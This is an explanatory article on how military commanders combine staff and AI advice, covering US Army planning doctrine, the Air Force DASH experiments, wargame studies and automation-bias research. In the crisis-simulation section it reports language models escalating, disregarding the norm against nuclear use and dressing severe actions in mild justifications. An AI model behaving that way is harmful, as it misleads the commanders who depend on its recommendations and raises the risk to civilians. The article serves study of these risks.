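# How military commanders weigh and combine the advice of human and machine advisers

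## Who advises a military commander, and where do machines fit in?

A military commander is the officer who holds authority over a force and answers for what it does. Commanders usually decide with help from a staff of officers, who gather information, work out what the force can do and propose plans. Software now does some of this work, such as labelling objects in drone video, summarising reports or drafting options for an attack. An adviser is any person or machine whose estimate, forecast or recommendation reaches the commander before a decision. Advisers vary in accuracy, often draw on the same information, and disagree. How a commander should weigh their advice is a question of military procedure, psychology and statistics.

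### The staff and its running estimates

Commanders have staffs because one person cannot take in everything that bears on a decision. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes staffs as a way of spreading a mental load. Intelligence changes by the hour and units move or run short of fuel, so each staff section tracks one part of the situation and passes its judgment upward. A US Army headquarters has sections for intelligence, movement and manoeuvre, fires (artillery and other long-range weapons), protection, and sustainment (supply, personnel and medical care). A chief of staff, or in smaller units an executive officer, coordinates them.

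Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. In an example from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand. The logistics officer deduces that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The officer then recommends asking higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and, in case it does not arrive, setting a line beyond which the brigade will not advance.

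Many running estimates stop at the first of those stages. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues report in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on large-scale combat operations, that commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need to decide. Staffs brief percentages and quantities of supplies without working out what they mean for the operation, and the usual templates put conclusions and recommendations last. Villanueva and colleagues propose briefing the conclusions first and keeping the data ready for anyone who asks. That saves the commander time but makes the advice harder to weigh, because two sections can reach the same conclusion from the same doubtful report, and nobody can tell from the conclusions alone.

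### From mission to order

A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out a mission. In US Army planning, it is valid only if it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the alternatives. The Army develops and compares these plans through its seven-step military decision-making process. The governing doctrine is Field Manual 5-0 of May 2022. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) is a companion handbook to that manual, and the 2020 guide describes the working techniques.

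| Step | What happens | Where judgments combine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff assembles, updates its running estimates and allots the time | Hardly at all: each section works in its own field |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff studies the task, the enemy and the ground, and proposes criteria for judging plans | Several sections contribute to one picture of the situation |
| 3. Course of action development | Planners draft one or more plans | Planners form a joint view of the two sides' relative strength |
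| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff war-games each plan, with intelligence officers playing the enemy | Each section judges whether the plan works in its field |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff scores the plans against the criteria | Many scores become one recommendation |
| 6. Course of action approval | The commander picks, changes or rejects a plan | The recommendation meets the commander's own judgment |
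| 7. Orders production | The staff writes and issues the order | Hardly at all: the commander has decided |

All of this happens under time pressure. As a rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units to prepare, so the headquarters has at most a third for its own planning. When time is very short, the commander can order the staff to develop a single course of action, which leaves them no alternatives to compare.

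In step 5, the Army comes closest to combining advice by formula. The usual tool is a decision matrix, a table with the plans along one side and the criteria along the other. The U.S. Army guide's sample criteria are casualties, the hours before the enemy reaches a given line, and the number of changes a plan requires in how units are grouped. In one scoring technique, the staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 as the best, and adds up the ranks. The plan with the lowest total comes out best. The guide warns that this can make a gallon of fuel count for as much as a casualty. Suppose plan A would result in 40 casualties and use 50,001 gallons of fuel, and plan B would result in 90 casualties and use 50,000 gallons. Plan A ranks first on casualties and second on fuel, and plan B does the reverse, so both total three.

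A more refined technique in the same guide gives the worst plan on each criterion 0, the best 100, and the others a score in proportion. With only two plans, it produces the same tie, at 100 points each, because on each criterion one plan gets 0 and the other gets 100. The commander can break the tie by giving casualties more weight than fuel, but the result then depends on those weights, which are the commander's own judgment of what matters.

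The comparison can also give the commander very little information, even when the staff unanimously prefers one plan, because the alternatives may not be serious. Brender, who has taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that staffs grow used to producing the one plan they were told to produce, along with "two throwaways".

If the staff cannot agree, the chief of staff or executive officer decides which course to recommend. The guide adds that the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement and discuss it. Otherwise, the commander would see only a single recommended plan and could not tell whether the sections were unanimous or narrowly split.

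### One person decides

In all of these procedures, the commander decides and the staff does not vote. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander, whom the staff supports. At step 6 the commander may choose the course that seems best, modify it, reject every option or give the staff an entirely different plan to develop. The main outside limit is the next commander up, who must approve any risk that might imperil the higher headquarters' mission.

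Unlike the chair of a committee that votes, a commander doesn't have to accept the result that a voting rule produces. The commander can side with one section against four, perhaps because that section knows the ground or because the other four are repeating a single report, and can also ask for reasons or more information. This freedom is valuable when advisers are unequal, as they nearly always are. But because the commander does the final weighing mentally, nobody else can check how much weight each piece of advice received. A commander can still use the result of a vote or a formula as further advice.

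### Estimates, forecasts and recommendations

The logistics officer with 200,000 gallons of fuel gave the commander an estimate of a fact (how much fuel there is), a forecast (how long it will last) and a recommended action (ask for more, and limit the advance). Staff briefings tend to mix these three kinds of advice, but they need to be separated because they do not combine in the same way.

An estimate concerns something that is already true or false, even if no one knows which, so advisers can be compared by how often their past estimates were right. Estimates can also be averaged. If one officer puts an enemy force at 20 tanks and another at 30, then 25 is a reasonable compromise, unless both officers had a reason to skew their estimates in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) recounts that American units in Vietnam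 exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please superiors. Averaging more of those counts would not have removed the exaggeration.

When a commander receives a forecast, the outcome is not yet settled, and the commander's next action may change it. In a report on AI for operational decisions, the Georgetown University research centre CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour. Predicting when a column of trucks will reach a bridge, given its speed, is the first kind, and predicting whether the enemy will send the column across is the second. CSET argues that predictions of the second kind lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and that some uncertainty will always remain. Probabilities from several forecasters can still be combined into one figure, but a record of how good each forecaster has been is harder to obtain because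 data on combat are scarce.

A recommendation combines estimates and forecasts with a judgment about what matters, such as how many casualties a day's delay is worth or how much risk to civilians is tolerable. Two advisers can therefore agree on every fact and probability and still recommend opposite courses. Recommendations also cannot be averaged. If one adviser would pass a lake to the north and another to the south, the average of the two routes runs through the water. The Army describes the best course of action as one that fits the commander's intent and tolerance for risk, so a recommendation cannot be correct in the same way as a fuel reading. A commander facing two recommendations has to choose one, build a third, or find out which estimate, forecast or value the advisers disagree about.

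### The machine advisers

An AI decision support system is software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who makes the decision. The US armed forces now use several kinds.

The Maven Smart System is a targeting tool that combines feeds from many sensors and databases in one display. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes computer-vision models that find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. The user can select one, see which aircraft or weapons are in the area, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The box is an estimate of what is there and the comparison is a step towards recommending what to do, but both appear on the same screen within moments. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that US forces had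 used Maven in combat.

Language-model assistants are more general and, for now, further from the fighting. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, opened a platform called GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. Its announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), names Google's Gemini as the first model. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's assistant, followed on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the department announced a military version of Grok the same day. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning and logistics, that can serve more than three million people. A staff officer can thus put the same planning question to models from several companies,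 but may not give ChatGPT Mil classified intelligence about the enemy.

Systems of agents go further because they do not wait for a question. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, consulting databases and other software. The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. In terms of the seven steps, such a system covers the work from the running estimate to the drafting of courses of action. The department promises rigorous testing during development and fielding, but the announcement contains no figures on how good the options are.

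It is uncertain how far any of this has changed a staff's daily work. Canter, who has served as a staff officer in the Pentagon, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) that officers there do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956: make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices. Richards and Arrington, who write about headquarters in the field rather than the Washington bureaucracy, expect AI to do much of the work of keeping running estimates up to date and to allow smaller staffs.

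Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. In Brazil, military AI has mostly been used to detect, classify and track objects, in systems that are not connected to one another. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design that would connect them across the navy, army and air force. A coordinating agent would split a commander's request into parts, pass these to specialised agents and return a recommendation with the chain of evidence behind it. A human would have to approve anything that could affect operational or weapon systems. The design is a concept, and Brazil has not fielded it. Russia and Ukraine are working under the pressure of war, and Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, describes both as racing to improve AI systems that speed up targeting and battlefield analysis.

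### Advice and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly been about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. A decision support system instead provides an estimate, a forecast or an option, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. The Department of War makes this distinction for Agent Network, which it says does not autonomously select or strike targets, and Braga and colleagues exclude any autonomous use of force from their design.

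The line between advising and acting is less clear in practice than on paper. In the demonstrations of Maven that CSIS describes, the operator who accepts a machine-labelled target can order the strike through the same interface. If that operator approves every labelled target without looking further, the software is an adviser in name only, and its errors lead to strikes almost as directly as an autonomous weapon's would. The software remains an adviser only if the operator has the time, information and willingness to reject its targets.

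### A convoy on the road

In a simple hypothetical case, a drone films a column of trucks heading towards the front, and the commander must judge whether the convoy is military or civilian. Several officers give their opinions, and each officer is right 70 per cent of the time. A machine that classifies vehicles is right 80 per cent of the time. These rates are the same for military and civilian convoys, so an officer mistakes 30 out of 100 military convoys for civilian and 30 out of 100 civilian convoys for military. Both kinds of convoy use the road equally often, so the odds are even before the commander hears any advice. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any fielded system.

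The machine is the most accurate single adviser, with 20 errors in 100 cases to an officer's 30. If three officers judge the convoy to be military and the machine classifies it as civilian, a commander who follows the majority will treat it as military, while one who follows the most accurate adviser will treat it as civilian. The officers' agreement means a good deal if each judged separately from different evidence, but it may be worth little more than one officer's opinion if all three watched the same few seconds of video and talked it over. Even with a good estimate, the commander must still decide what to order. A commander who thinks there is a three in four chance that the trucks are military may still let them pass, because there is a one in four chance that they are carrying refugees.

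## How good is machine advice compared with that of staff officers?

The commander watching the convoy knew that the machine was right 80 per cent of the time and each officer 70 per cent. Real commanders seldom have such figures. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tried to produce comparable figures by giving similar planning problems to military crews and to software and comparing the results. Other researchers have tested language models on wargames that people had already played. The machines were faster in every trial that measured time. The quality of their advice depended heavily on the task and on the testers' criteria.

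### The DASH experiments

The Air Force runs a series of two-week sprints called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint covers one kind of decision. The crews are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and they work through simulated scenarios in Las Vegas. Software developers watch the crews work without machine help, then write tools and adjust them as the crews try them.

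In the first sprint, in April 2025, the crews played one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the Air Force's headline result was a sevenfold gain in speed, and that the tools led to no more mistakes than people made. Because the crews had already practised once before they got the prototypes, practice could account for part of the gain, though it alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

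In the second sprint, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available aircraft, ship, missile battery or other system to destroy a given target. Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built tools for this. Officials then gave accounts of the results that do not match. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the series, gave reporters one set of figures, which appears in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The official release is the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* includes a statement from Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director.

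| Origin of the figures | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Claude | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 for people | Some options not completely viable |
| Official release | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people | On a par with people |
| Colonel Ohlund | 16 times faster than people | 30 times as many as people | Error rates similar to people's |

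General Claude's figures imply that the tool is 120 times faster and offers about three times as many options. Breaking Defense combined the two into plans per second and got a 400-fold difference. Ohlund's figures show a much smaller gain in speed and a much larger gain in the number of options. None of these accounts explains the discrepancy or gives the underlying counts, so the following explanations are guesses. The general may have been describing one tool on one problem, since two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the release, or about 300 per problem. On speed, a sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute, which might be how long a crew took with a tool's help, including reading time.

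The accounts of quality are easier to reconcile, because a tool can be as accurate as people and still be wrong fairly often. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, although Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a tool that lists ten options gives the commander seven good ones and three bad ones on average, while an equally accurate crew that offers three options gives about two good ones and one bad one.

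The bad advice was also hard to spot. In General Claude's example, the machine proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer who did not know that weapon would have had no reason to object. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left the developers too little time to build in checks.

### The 97 per cent result

The machines did best in the third sprint, in September 2025. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action, such as striking a target from the air, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. According to Henley's official account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, crews typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

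Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had one hour, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The organisers also replaced the classified weapons data that crews normally use with unclassified approximations so that civilian companies could take part. People and machines received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in total, but the people forgot or misremembered some of what they read.

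The unfamiliar setting weakens the experiment less than it might seem, because officers in war also face strange problems with little time, and the software had no experience of joint operations either. But the officers were still at a disadvantage, so it would be a mistake to apply the 48 per cent figure to an experienced crew planning a routine airstrike.

A more serious difficulty is that the company that made the best tool had prepared the data. It had put all the figures into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use. In a working headquarters, reports arrive in whatever form the sender chose. Somebody would have to do the same preparation during the operation before the tool could be expected to perform as well.

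The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 per cent is a typical figure for the crews. Picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose that each of the six tools produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and that evaluators judged 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would get 29 or more right, or about 97 per cent, is roughly 70 per cent. The Air Force accounts do not give the number of plans, so outsiders cannot work out how much luck contributed. But such luck cannot explain a gap as wide as 97 against 48, so the best tool was almost certainly better than these crews at this task, with these data.

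### Chains of tools

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools, each from a different team. One recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons for doing it, and the third built a plan around the chosen match. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a battle manager as saying that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the team could now complete five or six in that time. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, the data were still being analysed when Ohlund spoke to the press. Neither article includes a viability score, nor does Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers another sprint in the series.

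A score for the whole chain would be useful because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 91 per cent of the time. Ohlund counts 13 steps in making an executable plan, including generating courses of action. At the same rate, all 13 would succeed only about 67 per cent of the time. People checking the work between steps would catch some of the errors but slow the process.

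The scores are also harder to generalise because of how the Air Force develops these tools. During the May experiment, the developers sat directly behind the crews and changed the software in response to complaints. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the experiment, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of the plans in the second week. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it means that the last runs tested the tools on the kind of problem that the developers had just spent days fitting them to.

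### Planning tests against officers and students

Outside the Air Force series, the comparisons are smaller. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) used a ten-question doctrine test to compare four Brazilian Air Force analysts with a system that looks up passages in manuals and answers with a small language model from 2024. Three analysts answered every question correctly, while the fourth analyst and the system each got eight right. The system took 7 minutes, and the analysts took between 15 and 42. A difference of two questions is too small to rank them, and advisers need more than knowledge of doctrine to give good advice.

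A trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College came closer to real staff work. It covered mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist and the student Skyler Kepley, reports that 14 students took about five hours to do the analysis in the usual way. Two others set up a group of AI agents and had a parallel briefing ready in two hours. The usual method therefore took roughly 70 person-hours, compared with four for the method using AI.

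Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent if they left out the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Risk assessments were also missing, because of gaps in the agents' instructions. A score of 100 per cent means an exact match with the human product, so the agents could lose marks for doing something better as well as for doing it worse. Weist and Kepley thought that the agents wrote clearer problem and mission statements than the students did. This was a single trial, and the article mentions no outside judges. But the agents save so much labour that using them would still be attractive even if the rating were much too generous, provided that someone checked the result.

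*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) measured language models against serving officers. The researchers removed the names, dates and places from ten battles so that the models would have to reason about each situation instead of remembering how it ended. As a check, they asked the models which battle each case resembled, and the models guessed wrong every time. Officers of several ranks analysed the same ten cases. The researchers conclude that models can be valuable as part of a team with people, but that it would be premature to let models command. They judged the answers partly by how closely they matched what had really happened, which is a weakness because a battle can be lost with a sound plan or won with a poor one.

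*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a language model to draft plans from a commander's mission and tested them in the computer game StarCraft II. The plans did better than those of programs that had learned by trial and error, and approached the level of human experts.

### Advice in a crisis

Planning tests mostly assess whether a plan would work. In crisis games, advisers also recommend how much force or pressure to use, and they can differ on this without either having made a mistake.

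Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students at American universities had received in four simulations. Three simulations were about international tensions in the Arctic, over Taiwan and in the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. The models included Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first round, which had 63 decisions, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, which had 45, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent.

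Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students about as often as chance would predict. The models were not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows which choices were best and the students were not experienced officers. But a model's agreement with people at the start of a crisis is a poor guide to whether it will agree with them later.

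Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Gemini and Claude, with the students somewhere in the middle. But the models justified their choices largely in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so a commander who skimmed the explanations could easily think the recommended actions were milder than they were.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put recent models in charge of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), summarising the results, reports that the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and that threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Under pressure the models reduced their violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. The models played only each other, so the results are evidence of how they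 behave but don't show whether human leaders would have done better.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a class exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which Army strategists worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The students had left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the machine did not bring it up either. In another game that month, the machine recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to notice. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. The software ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

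Concern about escalation goes back to studies of that generation of models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and were easily swayed by the framing of the scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which five models each ran simulations with eight countries and all five were prone to sudden escalation. Newer models still escalate, but in the comparison by Solopova and colleagues people did too, to a degree within the models' range. Whether the models of late 2026 are more aggressive than experienced officers is an open question.

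### What a viability score leaves out

The Air Force accounts do not explain what the DASH evaluators meant by "viable and tactically valid", or whether a plan had to pass all five of the Army's tests for a valid course of action. The one fault General Claude described, the infrared weapon under cloud, concerns feasibility, because the plan would not have worked as written.

A commander who has several workable plans mostly needs advice on which to choose, and a viability score does not measure the quality of that advice. Two plans to protect a drifting ship might both work, for example, but only one might expose a tanker aircraft to enemy missiles. Both would count as viable, so the score would be the same whichever the machine put first. The score also treats all failures alike, so a plan that hits a friendly vessel lowers the score no more than a plan that wastes an hour.

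*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes using a simulated battle to compare plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. These measures are closer than viability to what the commander wants to know, but they are only as good as the simulation. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that hardly any models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Viability is a more modest standard, but an expert can check it by reading the plan.

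This kind of evaluation will become less informative as the experiments grow more ambitious. Ohlund wants future sprints to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where planners must weigh one loss against another. Evaluators could still reject plans that would not work, but expert judges might disagree about how to rank the rest.

### From an average to a single plan

A commander cannot tell how reliable a particular plan is from an adviser's average quality over many cases, even if that average is measured perfectly. Suppose that the convoy machine is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent under cloud, and that two-thirds of its test cases had clear weather. Its average is then 80 per cent. If an officer is right 70 per cent of the time in any weather, the machine is much the better adviser on a clear day, but the commander should prefer the officer under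 cloud. In a region where it is cloudy half the time, the machine's average would drop to about 73 per cent without any change in the software.

Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, and that operators cannot always tell when this is happening. The DASH simulation, for example, could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. A score of 97 per cent in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would perform in a week of storms.

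Language models add another source of variation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites evidence that rewording the prompt in a crisis simulation, or just rerunning it, changes the models' decisions. A commander who asks once gets one of several answers the model might have given.

A separate statement of confidence for each piece of advice would help, as long as it is well calibrated, meaning that advice given with 90 per cent confidence turns out right about 90 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough. If the convoy machine attached 80 per cent confidence to every label, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but the commander could not tell that its labels were less reliable for trucks under cloud. If it attached 95 per cent to its labels in clear weather and 50 per cent to those under cloud, it would be just as well calibrated, and the commander could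 see when to rely on the officers instead.

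## How do commanders weigh human and machine advice?

A commander who knows how confident a machine is in its advice must still decide how much to change a judgment he or she has already made. Psychologists have studied this decision in more than a hundred experiments, mostly with civilians answering questions on a computer. There is much less behavioural evidence from military personnel. The main recent study tested officer cadets, and the best-developed theory of how leaders use a specialised staff is based on laboratory simulations of a naval command team.

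### The weight of advice

The usual method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm. Because participants commit themselves to a number before they see the advice, the experimenter can calculate how much the advice moved them:

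weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a commander thinks there are 20 tanks behind a ridge, a machine counts 30, and the commander settles on 24. The commander's estimate rose by 4 out of a possible 10, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the commander had stayed at 20 and 1 if the commander had accepted 30.

If the commander reacted against the machine and went down to 18, the formula would give a weight of −0.2. Researchers usually record such cases as 0, which pushes their averages up slightly. The formula also works only with numbers, so it cannot describe a commander's choice between two routes.

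*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found that, on average, people moved 39 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. Psychologists call this preference for one's own estimate egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If so, commanders might give their staffs' advice too little weight when staffs brief the conclusions first and hold back the data, as Villanueva and colleagues propose for Army staffs.

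The experimenters' description of the adviser had the clearest effect. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice if the description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent if the description was neutral and 48 per cent if it suggested good advice, for instance by calling the adviser an expert. They gave an adviser with a bad reputation almost as much weight as one they knew nothing about. Age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference. The actual accuracy of the advice seemed to matter less than the adviser's reputation, although Bailey and colleagues could establish accuracy for only 35 per cent of the results.

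The type of question also affected how much participants relied on advice. When they had no information about the adviser's quality, they moved 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. A commander who followed the same pattern would rely more on advice about what the enemy will do than on advice about how many tanks the enemy has. That would be unfortunate, because advisers have much less evidence when they predict human behaviour.

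Whether a weight of 39 per cent is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the commander. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best policy is to average their estimates, which halves the commander's average squared error. A weight of 0.39 does nearly as well, reducing it by 48 per cent. If the machine's errors are typically half the size of the commander's, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the squared error by 80 per cent. A weight of 0.39 then reduces it by only 59 per cent, leaving about twice as much squared error as the best weight would.

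The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a headquarters. Fewer than 6 per cent of the studies looked at the effect of receiving several pieces of advice, and participants met their adviser face to face in only two of the 129 samples. A commander, however, can question the intelligence officer, notice hesitation and remember how the last estimate turned out.

### What the average hides

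People can have an average weight of 0.39 without typically moving 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. Someone who ignores the advice in 61 cases out of 100 and adopts it completely in the other 39 has the same average. The psychologists Soll and Larrick found that weights clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1, which means that people sometimes ignored the advice, sometimes averaged it with their own view and sometimes adopted it completely.

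A commander who averages the human and machine estimates limits the damage when either is badly wrong. Choosing one estimate can do better, but only if the commander can tell which is right in that case.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same mixture in people advised by a computer. The 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a moving pattern, saw the computer's recommendation, answered again and then learned the true figure. The computer was accurate in the first and last of the experiment's three phases. In at least one of those two phases, 77 participants were best described as moving a constant fraction of the way towards the recommendation, however far it was from their own answer. Only 36 fitted that description in both.

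These data also had clusters at 0 and 1, but largely because of how researchers process the numbers. About 26 per cent of the weights fell below 0 or above 1, often because a participant's hand slipped slightly on the mouse, and researchers usually move all such values to the nearest end of the scale. In Soll and Larrick's data only 4.6 per cent fell outside the range, so their clusters are probably real.

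The tasks probably explain why the two experiments had different results. The participants who averaged had made the same judgment about a hundred times and had learned the correct answer each time. Soll and Larrick asked varied questions and gave no feedback. Commanders also make varied decisions and often learn the right answer late or never, so in war they seem more likely to ignore some advice, adopt some, and average the rest with their own judgment.

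### Trust after a mistake

Love and colleagues also temporarily made their computer's advice less accurate to see how people would react. In the first phase, the computer's average error was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 3.06 for the participants' own first answers, and participants gave its advice a weight of 0.57. When its average error rose to 5 points, the weight fell to 0.32. When the computer returned to its original accuracy, the weight recovered only to 0.46.

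This lingering distrust made people less accurate. Their final answers were off by 1.58 points on average in the first phase and by 1.79 in the last, even though their unaided answers had improved with practice. In both phases, they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the computer's answers.

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review of 120 articles, found that past mistakes tend to count more heavily against AI advisers than against human ones. It also reports that people may be more receptive to human experts in situations that provoke emotion, and that the way an adviser is introduced may explain why people use machine advice in some studies and discount it in others.

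Commanders can reasonably judge a machine more harshly than an officer for the same mistake. An officer who recommends an infrared weapon on a cloudy day might not do it again, but software with that fault may repeat it on every cloudy day and in every headquarters that uses it. But developers can remove such a fault completely. In the Air Force's second sprint, a single fix would have made one tool much more reliable. If the crews had kept judging the tool by its earlier mistakes, they would have wasted much of that improvement.

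### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice when one could have known better. A commander may act on a false recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is right, or that is known to be more reliable than the alternative.

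The outcome alone does not show whether a commander trusted the machine too much or too little. A commander who always follows the convoy machine will sometimes be wrong, but this is automation bias only if there was some sign of the error, such as children visible in the back of a truck. Similarly, a commander may have a good reason to doubt the machine on a cloudy day and still be wrong.

More accurate machines may make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who seldom see a tool fail have little reason to keep checking it. Aversion to automation can be just as dangerous. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, in the paper's account,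 rejected a correct identification by the ship's own system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education.

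The participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the image obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it had either been extensively tested and trained for these conditions ("high confidence") or was still being tested and trained ("low confidence"). Some of the advice, selected at random, was wrong.

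| How often participants changed their answer | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low-confidence adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as poorly tested. Whether the adviser was described as a human or a machine made no significant difference to them. Neither the description of testing nor that of the adviser as human or machine had a significant effect on members of the public, who changed their answers much more often than the cadets. The paper's summary tables give higher rates for both groups, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without an explanation, but the gap between the groups is large in both sets of figures.

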